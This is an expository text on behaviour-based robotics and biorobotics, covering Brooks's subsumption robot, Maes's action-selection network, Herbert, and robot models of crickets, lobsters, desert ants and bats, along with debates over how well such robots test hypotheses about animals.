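| 0: avoid | Sonar locates obstacles. Feelforce adds up their repulsion. Runaway moves the robot away from them. Collide stops it if something is straight ahead. Turn and Forward drive the motors. | Finds an open space and stays there until something approaches |
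| 1: wander | Wander chooses headings. Avoid adjusts them for obstacles. | Sets off in random directions without hitting things |
| 2: explore | Whenlook starts a search when the robot has been idle. A corridor finder picks a destination. Pathplan steers towards it. Integrate adds up the distance and turns so far. | Heads for distant places that look reachable |

With only layer 0 running, two people could herd the robot through doors and between rows of disk drives by walking towards it.

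### When somebody steps in front of the robot

Suppose all three layers are running and the robot has been idle for a few seconds.

1. Whenlook inhibits Wander, so that the robot stays still during the search, and resets Pathplan and Integrate.
2. The corridor finder picks a stretch of free space, and Pathplan receives it as an angle to turn and a distance to travel.
3. Pathplan sends a heading to Avoid. This message suppresses any heading from Wander.
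4. Avoid passes a command to Turn, suppressing any command from Runaway. The robot turns and rolls forward.
5. Somebody steps into its path. Collide sends a halt signal and Forward stops the robot, which makes Turn ready for a new command.
6. Feelforce treats each obstacle as a source of repulsion that weakens with the square of its distance. Avoid adds the total to Pathplan's heading, and the robot sets off at an angle.
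7. Integrate reports how far the robot has actually moved, and Pathplan sends a new heading towards the destination. This continues until the robot is close enough, and then it goes back to wandering.

To illustrate the sum in step 6 with invented numbers, suppose the destination pulls the robot straight ahead with a strength of 1. A person ahead and to the left pushes it 0.5 backwards and 0.5 to the right. The total is 0.5 ahead and 0.5 to the right, so the robot turns 45 degrees to the right. If the person were twice as far away, the push would be a quarter as strong and the robot would turn less.

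Pathplan stores a destination, and Integrate stores an estimate of the robot's movement so far. But no module stores a route around the person, so the robot has no route to revise if the person moves again.

The same addition can leave the robot stuck. If a sonar error puts the destination behind a wall, the robot approaches until the wall's push nearly cancels the destination's pull. The remaining movement is too small for Avoid to act on, so the robot stops. After a few seconds, Whenlook detects that the robot is idle and starts a new search. This usually works well, and it needs no module that recognises walls or failed plans. However, Brooks describes no record of failed destinations, so the same sonar error could presumably send the robot back to the same wall.

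Brooks reported that the physical robot had spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without colliding with anything, though he added that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". The trial showed that the layers can produce this behaviour, but it was too short to show how reliable they are. The exploring layer also lacked its planned stereo vision, which did not exist yet, so a sonar program found the corridors instead. Still, the robot's lowest layer dealt with moving people, which Shakey never had to do.

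### Following a wall without a module for it

Brooks's robot has a module that avoids obstacles. Maja Matarić's wall follower is a better example of emergent behaviour, because neither of its two opposing modules follows walls by itself.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Matarić's robot. Suppose the robot measures its distance from a long, straight wall and then rolls 20 centimetres, over and over. If the distance is more than 60 centimetres, the first module turns the robot 10 degrees towards the wall before it rolls. If the distance is less than 40 centimetres, the second module turns it 10 degrees away. Between 40 and 60, neither module turns it. The robot starts 70 centimetres from the wall and parallel to it.

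| Moves | Module that steers | Direction after these moves | Distance from the wall after these moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Towards | 20° towards the wall | 60 cm |
| 3–5 | Neither | 20° towards the wall | 39 cm |
| 6–9 | Away | 20° away from the wall | 46 cm |
| 10–12 | Neither | 20° away from the wall | 67 cm |
| 13–14 | Towards | Parallel | 70 cm |

The 60 in the first row is rounded from 59.7, so the first module stops steering. After fourteen moves the robot is again parallel to the wall at 70 centimetres. It repeats this weaving pattern until the wall ends, never coming closer than about 36 centimetres.

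Neither module represents the wall, a direction along it or a path. Each compares one number with a threshold. The robot follows the wall because each turn changes the next distance reading, which determines the next turn. In another paper, Brooks similarly says that an observer can see planning and learning happen in the complete system, although no module is a planner or a learner.

Maes argues that emergent behaviour is often more robust than behaviour a programmer has organised from the top down, because no component is more critical than another. But the wall follower's components are not equally critical. If the module that steers towards the wall fails, the robot drifts away and never comes back. In Brooks's robot, only the higher layers can fail without much harm. If the Turn module fails, the robot cannot steer at all.

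### Simon's ant

The table of moves describes a robot beside a straight wall. With the same two modules, the robot would follow a much more complicated path along a wall with alcoves and pillars. Similarly, the path of Herbert Simon's ant winds largely because of the pebbles on the beach.

Suppose the ant has only two rules. It heads for its nest, and if something blocks the way, it turns left until the way is clear and walks past. On a bare tabletop its path is a straight line. On a beach with a hundred pebbles in the way, the path might have a hundred bends, and describing it would take a long list of positions and angles. An experimenter could test whether the pebbles cause the bends by moving the pebbles and seeing if the bends move with them. If the ant keeps turning in the old places, it has probably memorised a route.

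According to Maes, Simon mused that human behaviour might be similar. Brooks made the idea the first of nine "dogmatic principles" behind his robot.

An ant with a detailed map of the beach would have to go around the pebbles too, so Simon's example does not show that any particular animal has a simple mechanism. A simple mechanism also has to suit its surroundings. The ant with two rules could walk into a horseshoe of pebbles, turn, head for its nest again and end up back in the horseshoe.

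### Maes's action-selection network

The wiring in Brooks's robot fixes its priorities in advance. Maes wanted a robot's priorities to change with its goals and circumstances, without a planner that searches for a sequence of actions. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) summarises the network she designed to do this.

Each module has a list of conditions that must be true before it can act, a list of statements that its action should make true, and a list that it should make false. These are the same kinds of list that Shakey's planner used. For example, a module for picking up a board requires a board within reach and an empty hand. Its action puts the board in the hand, so the hand is no longer empty. Each module also has an activation level, a number that rises and falls. At every time step, the program does the following:

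1. **It adds activation from outside.** A module gains activation if the sensors detect some of its conditions, and also if its action would achieve one of the robot's goals. Stronger goals add more. A module loses activation if it would undo a goal that the robot has already achieved.
2. **It spreads activation between modules.** A module that is ready to act passes some activation to modules that could follow it. A module that is not ready passes some to modules that could supply its missing conditions. Every module reduces the activation of modules that would undo conditions it needs.
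3. **It adjusts the levels.** A decay function keeps the total activation within bounds.
4. **It chooses an action.** A module acts if all its conditions are true, its activation is above a threshold, and no other module that meets these requirements has more. The program breaks ties at random and resets the chosen module's activation to zero.

Suppose a robot has the goal of sanding a board within reach. The sanding module gains activation from the goal, but it can't act because the board is not in the robot's hand, so it passes activation to the module for picking up the board. That module also gains activation from the sensors, and it acts once its activation exceeds the threshold. The sanding module now has the condition it needs, and it reduces the activation of the module for putting the board down, because putting the board down would remove that condition.

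The robot picks up the board and sands it in the right order, but the program never writes out a list of the two actions. Maes says that such networks do plan in a sense, because activation builds up along a whole sequence of modules before the first one acts. The network has one central step, comparing the modules' activation levels, which is far simpler than searching through possible plans. The network also depends on its designer's description of what each action does. If the description is wrong, the robot will act wrongly, as Shakey would have.

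Five settings determine how the network behaves:

- **The threshold** trades speed for thought. A higher one lets activation spread for longer before a module acts.
- **The weight of goals** determines how strongly goals drive the choice.
- **The weight of sensor data** determines how strongly the current situation drives it.
- **The sensitivity to conflicts** determines how much the network avoids undoing what it has achieved or still needs.
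- **The average activation level** determines how much past activation counts. A higher level makes the robot persist with what it is doing, and a lower one makes it react faster to changes.

The following example of the last setting uses invented numbers and ignores decay and the links between modules. Suppose a robot is sanding, with 50 units of activation in its sanding module and 20 in its recharging module. The battery then runs low, so recharging gains 10 units per step and sanding only 5. Recharging overtakes sanding at the seventh step. If the average level were a fifth as high, the modules would start with 10 and 4 units, and recharging would overtake at the second step. The robot that switches sooner is less likely to run out of power, but more likely to stop sanding because of one false battery reading. Maes therefore recommends more persistence for a robot with unreliable sensors.

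Maes found these settings hard to choose by hand, partly because changing one affected the others. The network could also deadlock, with no module reaching the threshold, or loop through the same actions without progress. She added a second network of nine modules to adjust the first. One lowers the threshold when the first network takes longer to choose an action than the environment usually takes to change. Another lowers it repeatedly during a deadlock until some module can act.

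In her tests, Maes started with random settings and let both networks run until the second stopped making changes, which it always did. This shows that the process settles down, but it is weak evidence that the settings were good, since they were judged by the second network's own criteria.

Toby Tyrrell gave the original design a harder test in a detailed simulation of the choices a wild animal faces. His 1994 paper, *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*, argues that central features of the design prevent it from handling such choices well. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* reports that a reactive system organised as a hierarchy did better than fully parallel ones in the same simulated environment. A system can therefore respond quickly to events and still benefit from having some modules in charge of others.

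### Herbert and the soda cans

Jonathan Connell's robot Herbert was a more ambitious test of the subsumption approach. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes Herbert's only goal as collecting empty soda cans and bringing them back. It worked in an ordinary, unmodified office with people walking around. More than 40 behaviours ran on 24 loosely connected processors. Herbert found cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm, and used a compass and proximity sensors to get home.

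Gat considers Herbert the high point of the subsumption architecture, and wrote in 1998 that no robot built that way had matched its abilities since. But he calls it "very unreliable", and says there is no record of it ever completing a whole can retrieval without a mistake. Herbert showed only that a large collection of simple behaviours could attempt the whole job in a real office.

Gat contrasts Herbert with Tooth, a robot from the same year that picked up foam coffee cups and took them to a light bulb. Tooth and a later outdoor robot with the same kind of control ran dozens of trials without failing. Their software also had layers, but the higher layers gave the lower ones advice or input instead of overriding their results. Gat had a reason to favour this rival approach because he worked on it. He also concedes that Herbert had a much harder task because it used vision to find its cans.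 The comparison therefore does not establish that overriding made Herbert unreliable.

Gat takes a more specific explanation from Hartley, who tried the subsumption architecture and found that it was not modular enough. A higher layer interferes with signals inside a lower one, so its designer has to know how the lower layer works. A small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle itself, could require redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that a low-level behaviour sometimes needs to override a higher one.

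Brooks had proposed reducing the wiring by letting modules communicate through the world, so that one module's action changes what another senses. Hartley found this useful in only a few cases, because similar situations can call for different actions. For example, a robot standing at a table with a can in its hand may have just picked it up or be about to put it down. Its sensors might give the same readings in both cases, so it needs some memory of what it was doing.

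Memory can also make up for poor sensors. Gat notes that a smooth wall can reflect sonar away from a robot, so the robot seems to have open space ahead. A robot that responds only to current readings may then drive into the wall, but one that remembers the wall for a while can avoid it. Removing stored information to keep it from going out of date also removes this protection.

### Predicting what the modules will do together

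Herbert's forty modules make 780 pairs that could interact. Most pairs may never affect each other, but the designer has to find out which ones do, and some problems may appear only when three or more modules act at once. Maes writes that the wiring between modules in such robots often becomes a "spaghetti" that is hard to debug. The architecture comes with past examples and a programming language, but little guidance on how to wire a new robot.

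Maes also points out that the subsumption architecture lets only one module control a motor at a time. If one module signals a gentle left turn and another a sharp one, the wiring can choose between them but cannot average them. Brooks worked around this limit for obstacles and headings by combining them inside the Avoid module. Using this solution widely will produce larger modules that each need more information about what the others do.

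Some researchers tried to design robots whose behaviour they could prove correct. Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein wrote programs that take a designer's description of a robot's goals and actions and turn it into a control circuit. By limiting goals and sensor readings to true or false, they could prove that the circuit would choose the right actions. This restriction makes some kinds of robot harder to build, and the proof depends on the designer's description being correct. Maes wrote in 1994 that the field was far from being able to prove in general what a network of modules would do.

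Part of the difficulty is that the behaviour depends on where the robot starts as well as on its modules. The wall follower with the invented numbers weaves safely for ever if it starts 70 centimetres from the wall. If it starts at 120 centimetres, the first module steers for six moves in a row, which leaves the robot heading for the wall at 60 degrees. The second module starts to turn it away on the eighth move, but it hits the wall on the tenth.

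Both modules work as designed in each case. Although the robot can act without a model of its surroundings, a designer who wants to guarantee that it will not crash needs one, and has to know how far away the robot may start, how sharply it can turn and what shapes the walls can have.

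## How were behaviour-based robots tested against animals?

Herbert collected soda cans, which no animal does, so nobody could compare its performance with an animal's. Many behaviour-based robots used ideas from biology, but Barbara Webb points out in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (2001) that their builders made no serious attempt to compare them with natural systems. She wanted to use robots to test hypotheses about particular animals, an approach known as biorobotics.

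Webb counts a robot as a model of an animal if it is a physical machine whose sensors and motors deal directly with its surroundings, and if its builders want to answer a question about a real animal. For example, one team built a robot to find out whether a single motion-sensitive circuit could control several of a fly's flight manoeuvres. Another team took steering methods from bees, but mainly to steer robots. Bad steering would mean failure for the second team, but it might teach the first team something about flies.

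The two aims often overlap, because an engineer who copies an animal first has to learn how it works. Webb also counts Walter's tortoises among the early examples of biorobotics, although they represented no particular species.

### How a female cricket hears where a male is

A male cricket sings by rubbing his wings together, and a female finds him by walking or flying towards the sound. In the species *Gryllus bimaculatus*, each chirp of the song has four syllables, which are bursts of a 4.7 kHz tone lasting about 20 milliseconds. The female has to distinguish this song from other sounds, work out its direction, and head for one male even when several are singing. She responds best when the syllables repeat at a certain rate.

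It seems natural to assume that one part of her nervous system recognises the song and another part locates it. Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, describe a series of robots that tested a simpler hypothesis, that a single mechanism does both. (Phonotaxis is movement towards sound.)

Even finding the song's direction is difficult, because a cricket's ears are only one or two centimetres apart and the song's wavelength is six or seven centimetres. The cricket does it using air tubes that connect the eardrums on its front legs. Sound reaches each eardrum from outside and, slightly later, from inside, and the eardrum responds to the difference in pressure.

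The robot imitated this with two microphones 18 millimetres apart and a circuit that delayed each signal by 53 microseconds before subtracting it from the other, as Webb and Reeve explain in *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour*. Suppose a song comes from directly to the left:

1. The sound reaches the left microphone, and reaches the right one about 53 microseconds later.
2. For the left ear, the circuit delays the right-hand signal by another 53 microseconds and subtracts it from the left-hand one. The two signals are now 106 microseconds apart, which is half a cycle at 4.7 kHz. The peaks of one coincide with the troughs of the other, so subtracting them gives a strong signal.
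3. For the right ear, the circuit delays the left-hand signal by 53 microseconds, which brings it into step with the right-hand one. Subtracting them gives almost nothing.

This arrangement also favours the right pitch, 4.7 kHz. At 9.4 kHz, 106 microseconds is a whole cycle, so a sound from the side would cancel at both ears. When the experimenters played two songs at different pitches, the robot was more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kHz, though it had no filter for pitch and no mechanism for choosing between songs.

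### Four neurons and a loudspeaker

Webb built her first robot cricket from Lego. The next version used a miniature wheeled robot called a Khepera. It could respond to recordings of real crickets, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*. A program simulated four neurons, with one auditory and one motor neuron on each side. The auditory neurons imitated a pair that biologists had identified in crickets and that seems critical for steering towards sound.

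Each auditory neuron excites the motor neuron on its own side and weakens the corresponding connection on the other side. A louder sound makes an auditory neuron fire sooner, so the side where the song is louder responds first and blocks the other. When a motor neuron fires, the robot turns to that side.

The circuit responds to the song's rhythm because a rapid series of spikes weakens the connection to the motor neuron, and the connection recovers only after a gap. As a result, only the start of each syllable has much effect, and several starts usually have to arrive close together to make the motor neuron fire. The robot does not turn if the syllables come too fast for the connection to recover, or so slowly that the effect of one fades before the next arrives. It therefore "recognises" the song only in the sense that other sounds do not steer it.

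To compare the robot with crickets walking on a treadmill, the experimenters let it turn on the spot without getting any closer to the loudspeaker. They played it syllables at nine different intervals, from 18 to 82 milliseconds. The robot tracked the sound at intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds, and did so best between 34 and 50, which closely resembles the preference that biologists had measured in crickets. Other trials repeated experiments that some biologists had taken as evidence for a separate recogniser:

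| Sound | What crickets do | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Song from directly overhead | Turn as if tracking it, though it has no direction | Meandered in the same way |
| Song overhead, with a continuous tone from one side | Turn away from the tone | Turned and tracked 180 degrees away from the tone |
| The same song from two loudspeakers | Approach one of them | Tracked one, preferring the louder |
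| Two songs, with syllables every 40 and every 60 milliseconds | Prefer the faster | Tracked the faster |

The trial with the tone is the most informative. An animal that turned towards the louder side would turn towards the tone. Biologists had therefore suggested that crickets filter the song on each side and compare the results. The robot turned without filtering or comparing. The tone exhausted the connection on the side it came from, so the song's rhythm got through only on the other side. The overhead song produced turns because the robot's left and right circuits were not perfectly matched, and Webb and Harrison saw no reason to think that a cricket's are.

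These matches are more impressive than the preference for certain syllable rates, because nobody had designed the circuit to choose between singers or to turn away from a tone. They still show that the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour, not that crickets use it. Webb and Harrison claimed only that the evidence so far did not require a more complex explanation, and said that further experiments on crickets would be needed to find out whether the animals work this way.

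### Measured paths across a room

A cricket has around 100,000 times as many neurons as the robot had, partly because it does much more than approach songs. Webb and Harrison added one more behaviour, the optomotor reflex, which keeps an insect on a straight course. If the whole visual scene seems to rotate, the insect has probably veered, and the reflex turns it back. Harrison had designed a chip that detected this rotation much as insect brains do. The Khepera was too small to carry the chip and its lens, so they moved their model of the cricket's ears and neurons to a larger robot, the Koala.

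Webb and Harrison first added the two steering signals together. Whenever the robot turned towards the song, the scene rotated and the reflex turned the robot away again. Biologists already knew of this problem in animals. One proposal is that the brain predicts the visual effect of each deliberate turn and cancels it, but the prediction would have to allow for surroundings that the animal has not yet seen. Webb and Harrison tried a simpler solution, in which each turn towards the song briefly switches the reflex off.

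They then measured the robot's paths to a loudspeaker several metres away:

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| No reflex | Reached the loudspeaker in all but two of 22 trials. Echoes seemed to cause the failures. |
| With the reflex | Reached it every time, but the paths were not significantly shorter or better aimed on average |
| Left motor 20 per cent faster, no reflex | Reached it in half of ten trials. In one trial the robot made a complete circle first. |
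| Left motor 20 per cent faster, with the reflex | Paths about as good as those without the faster motor |

The reflex barely helped at first because a wheeled robot on a flat floor already goes straight. Crickets often have uneven legs and walk on uneven ground, so the faster motor made the test more realistic.

An earlier experiment on crickets had seemed to show that they add the two signals together, the method that failed in the robot. Webb and Harrison noticed that the experiment had measured only the average direction of walking. A cricket that alternated between following the song and following the scene would have the same average. The work with the robot showed that the data had not ruled out switching, though it did not prove that crickets switch.

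### What real crickets did next

In the four-neuron circuit, the side that fires first controls the turn. If crickets work the same way, then when sound comes from both sides, they should turn towards the side where each pulse starts slightly earlier. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig tested crickets for this behaviour and did not find it.

They also measured the crickets' steering millisecond by millisecond, with results that Webb and Reeve call "rather surprising". The crickets steered slightly towards each pulse of sound within about 50 milliseconds. When alternate syllables came from the left and the right, they steered back and forth. They even turned towards a chirp with the wrong rhythm if it came in the middle of a normal song.

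No animal can work out the rate of a series of syllables after hearing only one. The turn must therefore come from a fast reflex that responds to sound of any rhythm, while a separate process recognises the song and strengthens the reflex over two to five seconds. The four-neuron robot had seemed to make a similar division unnecessary. But it had matched the animal only in its general heading over several seconds, and two quite different mechanisms can produce the same heading.

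Webb and Reeve changed the model accordingly. In the new circuit, a direct connection runs from the auditory neurons to the motors, but a "gate" neuron normally blocks it. Other neurons detect the song's rhythm and shut off this gate neuron. The revised robot turned towards each syllable of a split song. It also responded more strongly to a test pulse after a song than before one, and this effect faded over several seconds.

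The modellers still could not reproduce the exact timing of the cricket's responses with plausible settings. The robot also followed smooth curves when it crossed a room freely, while crickets walk in fairly straight stretches with pauses and sharp turns. Webb and Reeve thought the difference in paths might come from the way a cricket's legs turn its body, or from a difference between walking freely and on a treadmill.

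They were also unsure how the cricket detects rhythm. It could use connections that tire, or a neuron that resonates, responding best to pulses at its own frequency as a swing does to pushes. A swing also responds to a push on every second cycle, and a simulated neuron tuned to 25 pulses per second likewise had a second, smaller peak in its response at 12.5. The behaviour of a bushcricket, *Tettigonia cantans*, fits the resonance model well. Experiments on *Gryllus bimaculatus* had not shown the same pattern, so the two species may use different mechanisms.

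### A lobster robot that could not keep up

Lobsters find food by following its smell through the water. They detect chemicals with a pair of small antennae called antennules, so one hypothesis is that a lobster compares the smell at each antennule and turns towards the stronger one. Frank Grasso, Thomas Consi and others tested this kind of rule with RoboLobster, a lobster-sized underwater robot with two chemical sensors.

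Turbulence makes it difficult to follow a smell to its source. Grasso (2001), in *Invertebrate-Inspired Sensory-Motor Systems and Autonomous, Olfactory-Guided Exploration*, explains this with the Reynolds number, *Re* = *lU*/*ν*, where *l* is the length scale of interest, *U* is the speed of the fluid and *ν* is its kinematic viscosity. Below 1, viscosity dominates and a smell spreads smoothly from its source, as it does at the scale of bacteria. Well above 1, the flow breaks the smell into patches. In water moving at 5 centimetres per second, a 10-centimetre length scale gives a Reynolds number of about 5,000.

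An odour plume averaged over five minutes looks smooth and is strongest near the source. At any one moment, however, it consists of scattered patches with clean water between them. A lobster's left antennule may by chance be in a patch when its right is not, and the stronger smell may then point away from the food. Lobsters reach the source too quickly to have waited and averaged the signal.

In *Biomimetic robot lobster performs chemo-orientation in turbulence* (2000), Grasso, Consi and colleagues tested their two-sensor rules in a plume whose statistics they had measured. The rules worked only within a limited range of conditions. The robot's paths were more winding than a lobster's, and it found the source less often. The researchers concluded that lobsters must have some unidentified way of handling the patchy signal.

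The robot had two sensors at about the right scale and was tested in real turbulent water, so its failure is evidence against the idea that comparing signals from two points is all a lobster needs. Lobsters might still compare their antennules as part of a better strategy.

Grasso describes one such strategy, which biologists have found in moths and blue crabs. While the animal smells food, it moves upstream. When it loses the smell, it moves across the current until it finds the smell again. The tracker in Webster (2012) moves upstream whenever the smell exceeds a threshold, and it steers sideways by comparing sensors arranged like a blue crab's. About 80 per cent of its runs ended near the source, and both its success rate and its movements compared well with those of real crabs. The current may therefore supply information that RoboLobster's rules left out, though a match with crabs cannot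 show what lobsters do.

Consi, Grasso and colleagues (1995) report in *Explorations of Turbulent Odor Plumes with an Autonomous Underwater Robot* that an earlier version of the lobster robot made abrupt turns at irregular intervals in the centre of the tank, but swung regularly from side to side near the jet that released the chemical. Lobsters also change how they move as they approach a source. Grasso suggests that the structure of the plume may account for such changes, in which case an observer who credited the animal with two strategies would make the frame-of-reference mistake.

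### Robot ants in the Sahara

The desert ant *Cataglyphis* wanders far from its nest in search of food and then returns directly. Dimitrios Lambrinos, Ralf Möller and others tested several explanations of how it does this, using wheeled robots in the same desert. Webb summarises their work.

An ant could find its way home by path integration, which means keeping a running total of its movements. If it walks 30 metres north and then 40 metres east, the nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. To keep this total, the ant needs a compass. Light from the sky is polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate more in some directions than in others, and the pattern depends on the sun's position. Insects have three types of neuron that respond to different directions of polarisation, and the team gave the robot three matching sensors.

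Biologists had proposed that an ant turns until the response of these neurons peaks, which tells it where the sun is. The roboticists devised an alternative in which the ant works out its direction at once from the pattern of all three responses. This was much more efficient because the robot did not have to make a full turn for each compass reading. The robot also made smaller errors when returning to its starting point. These results give biologists a good reason to look for the more efficient mechanism in ants, but animals do not always use the method that works best on a robot.

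Errors build up in path integration, so ants also use landmarks near the nest. According to the "snapshot" hypothesis, an ant remembers the view from its nest and moves to make its current view match. The team tested this with a robot whose camera sat under a cone-shaped mirror, which gave it an all-round view. The robot found its way back using the same black cylinders that biologists had used with ants.

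They then tried a simpler version that stores much less. The robot represents each landmark by an arrow of fixed length pointing towards it, and remembers only the average of the arrows at the nest. Suppose the nest lies midway between a cylinder to the east and one to the west. At the nest the two arrows cancel, so the stored average is zero. If the robot is due north of the nest, both arrows point partly south, and their average points due south. The robot subtracts the stored average from the current one and gets an arrow pointing home.

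This version reproduced the same homing behaviour, so an ant may need to remember only a single arrow. But experiments that both versions pass cannot show which one the ant uses. The precision of the robot's homing did little to settle this either. Lambrinos and colleagues warned that it was hard to compare with an ant's because the two differ so much in size and movement.

### Webb's seven dimensions

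A wheeled ant with a camera resembles an ant in some ways and not in others. Webb proposed seven dimensions for describing such a model, and the four-neuron cricket illustrates each of them:

| Dimension | Question | The four-neuron cricket |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the model test a hypothesis about a real animal? | Yes, about how a female finds a male |
| Level | What are its basic units? | Single neurons and their connections |
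| Generality | How many kinds of animal does it represent? | Very few, since its ears suit one kind of song |
| Abstraction | How much does it leave out? | A great deal, including legs and nearly all the neurons |
| Structural accuracy | Do its mechanisms resemble the real ones? | The ears and auditory neurons do, but the link to the motors was a guess |
| Performance match | Does it behave like the animal? | Closely in its choice of songs, but not in its response to single syllables |
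| Medium | What is it made of? | Microphones, wheels and programmed neurons, with real sound |

Webb mainly argues that these dimensions are separate. For example, a detailed model may be inaccurate, and a model made of artificial neurons may not correspond to any real nervous system. People often praise a model as "realistic" without saying which of these qualities they mean. Webb thinks modellers should explain their choices, but she does not claim that one combination is correct.

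Some critics wanted a stricter standard. *Can robots without Hebbian plasticity make good models of adaptive behaviour?* (2001) answers no, and requires every variable in a model to have a real counterpart, including outputs that represent coordinated signals to muscles. Webb's robot cricket would fail because it has wheels. Webb and Harrison had defended the wheels because nearly all the available data described the path of the whole body. That was reasonable when they built the robot, but biologists later found that a cricket's legs change course mid-step when the sound changes direction. The robot's lack of legs may also explain why its paths were too smooth. Applying the critics' standard would have revealed this problem, but Webb could not have built a robot until biologists knew far more about crickets.

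Webb admitted that most biorobotic studies were still weak at assessing how well the robot's behaviour matched the animal's. One report said little more than that a robot's behaviour looked quite similar to a real moth's. Modellers can also adjust a robot's settings until its behaviour matches the animal's, or blame the animal data when it doesn't.

Webb also describes a study of human drawing that found a more convincing match. When people draw curves, they slow down in the tight parts, and a simple formula relates their speed to the curvature. Stefan Schaal and Dagmar Sternad wanted to know whether the nervous system contains this formula. They made the joints of a robot arm follow simple wave patterns taken from measurements of people. Although nobody had programmed the formula into the arm, it followed the formula in small drawings and departed from it in large ones, as people did. An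 arm programmed to follow the formula would not have departed from it. The formula may therefore be a by-product of the way joints move a hand.

### What makes a good experiment with a robot

Edoardo Datteri and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who study scientific method, asked what a researcher has to get right before a robot's behaviour can count as evidence about an animal. Datteri and Tamburrini (2007), in *Biorobotic Experiments for the Discovery of Biological Mechanisms*, discuss four requirements, and Webb's work provides an example of each:

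- **Translating the mechanism.** The researcher has to turn a description of the animal's mechanism into a description of the robot's. Webb's team turned air tubes into electronic delays.
- **Separating the model from the details.** Some features represent the animal, and others are there only to make the robot work. The spacing of the microphones represents the cricket, but the wheels do not.
- **Calibrating the robot.** Preliminary trials should show that the parts work as intended. Before Webb and Harrison added the visual reflex, they checked that the larger robot could still find the song without it.
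- **Watching for disturbances.** Something in the surroundings may affect the result. Without the echoes in the room, the robot might have reached the loudspeaker in all 22 trials.

Each of these steps adds assumptions, and the conclusion about the animal depends on all of them.

Datteri, Chaminade and Romano (2022), in *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”*, argue that a robot used to test a hypothesis about an animal only has to implement the hypothesised mechanism correctly. It does not have to look like the animal. If it implements the mechanism correctly and then fails, that can be good evidence against the hypothesis, even though the robot does not resemble the animal at all.

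Interpreting such a failure can still be difficult. *Is biorobotics science?* (Tamborini and Datteri, 2022) describes a robot used to test how bats avoid obstacles when echoes overlap too much for them to locate each object. The robot compared the loudness of the echoes at its two ears and turned away from the louder side. In one version the head stayed in line with the body, and in another the head also turned according to the difference in loudness. The robot hit fewer obstacles with its head fixed.

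Real bats do seem to turn their heads, however. The result counts against the idea that they steer through clutter with this combination of head turning and loudness. They may turn their heads according to some other rule, or they may get more information from the echoes than the robot did. The experimenters concluded that if a bat cannot work out the layout of its surroundings, turning its head is a disadvantage.

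### Why not use a simulation, or just study the animal?

Simulating both the cricket and the room would avoid hardware repairs. Webb's best argument for building a robot instead is that a simulated environment contains only what its programmer already thinks is important. If the programmer leaves out echoes, they can't make the simulated cricket lose its way. A real room or plume includes everything that affects the robot, whether or not anybody has thought of it. The bat researchers similarly said that simulating overlapping echoes would have required simplifications that might have invalidated the results.

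This argument is strongest where the physics is hard to calculate, as with turbulence, but even there researchers can compromise. Weissburg and Dusenbery (2002), in *Behavioral observations and computer simulations of blue crab movement*, tested tracking strategies on simulated crabs in recordings of real odour plumes. The patches of odour were real, but a simulated crab cannot stir the water as a real one does.

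Robots also introduce distortions. Webb and Reeve report that adapting their robot cricket to work outdoors gave it a wider turning circle, which made it harder to match a real cricket's path. A simulated insect can be the right size, have six legs, and run slower or faster than real time. In her reply to commentaries on her paper, Webb accepted that other methods may sometimes be more useful.

Simulation has improved since then, especially for the fruit fly. Neuroscientists have mapped the connections in an adult fly's brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues used this map to simulate more than 125,000 neurons. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted other neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding.

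That model had no body. NeuroMechFly v2, which Wang-Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, is a simulated fly with legs, vision and a sense of smell. In one demonstration, it followed another simulated fly using a visual network constrained by the wiring map. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed simulated fly that walks and flies realistically, but trained artificial networks control it rather than a copy of the fly's own wiring.

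These models have the opposite strengths to Webb's cricket, which had four partly hypothetical neurons but heard real sound in a real room. A simulated fly can have thousands of neurons connected as they are in the animal, but its programmers have to simulate the air, ground and smells. They also have to assume how each neuron responds to its inputs, because a wiring map does not show this. A realistic walk is therefore weak evidence that the simulated controls resemble a fly's, particularly if the researchers trained them to produce that walk.

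Building a robot as well as experimenting on animals lets researchers see what a proposed circuit would do in a moving body, and so which experiments on the animal would test it. Only experiments on crickets could show that the four-neuron circuit was wrong, and they eventually did. Technology Networks reports in *Mimicking Insects the Future of Robot Design* that Webb told a neuroscience meeting it is difficult to measure the activity of an insect's neurons while the insect runs or flies around its natural environment. Her team was testing ideas about ant navigation with a mobile phone on wheels, using the phone's camera and compass.

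### Robots that meet live animals

In some experiments, the robot interacts with a live animal. Datteri (2020), in *The Logic of Interactive Biorobotics*, argues that this is not the synthetic method. Webb studied the behaviour of a robot that took the place of a cricket, whereas researchers in an interactive experiment study how the animal reacts to the robot. The robot serves as a stimulus that they can control precisely, so it does not need to contain a theory of how the animal works.

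Datteri describes three such experiments:

- **Starlings.** Researchers covered robots with the skins of dead starlings and placed each live bird where it could see one. When the robot turned to gaze at an empty compartment, the live bird was more likely to look through a window into that compartment than when the robot gazed at the bird.
- **Zebrafish.** Live fish were attracted to a realistic robotic fish that moved in three dimensions. They were not attracted to the same replica when it stayed still, or to a transparent one that moved.
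- **Locusts.** A robotic gecko repeatedly "attacked" locusts from one side. When it later attacked from the front, locusts that had experienced attacks from the left jumped to the right more often, and the reverse. The training did not affect which eye they used to keep watch.

In these experiments, unlike Webb's, it often matters whether the robot looks and moves like an animal. Datteri distinguishes "proximal" studies, whose conclusions are about how animals react to robots, from "distal" ones, whose conclusions are about how animals react to each other. The zebrafish experiment directly supports a proximal conclusion, that this replica attracts fish when it moves this way.

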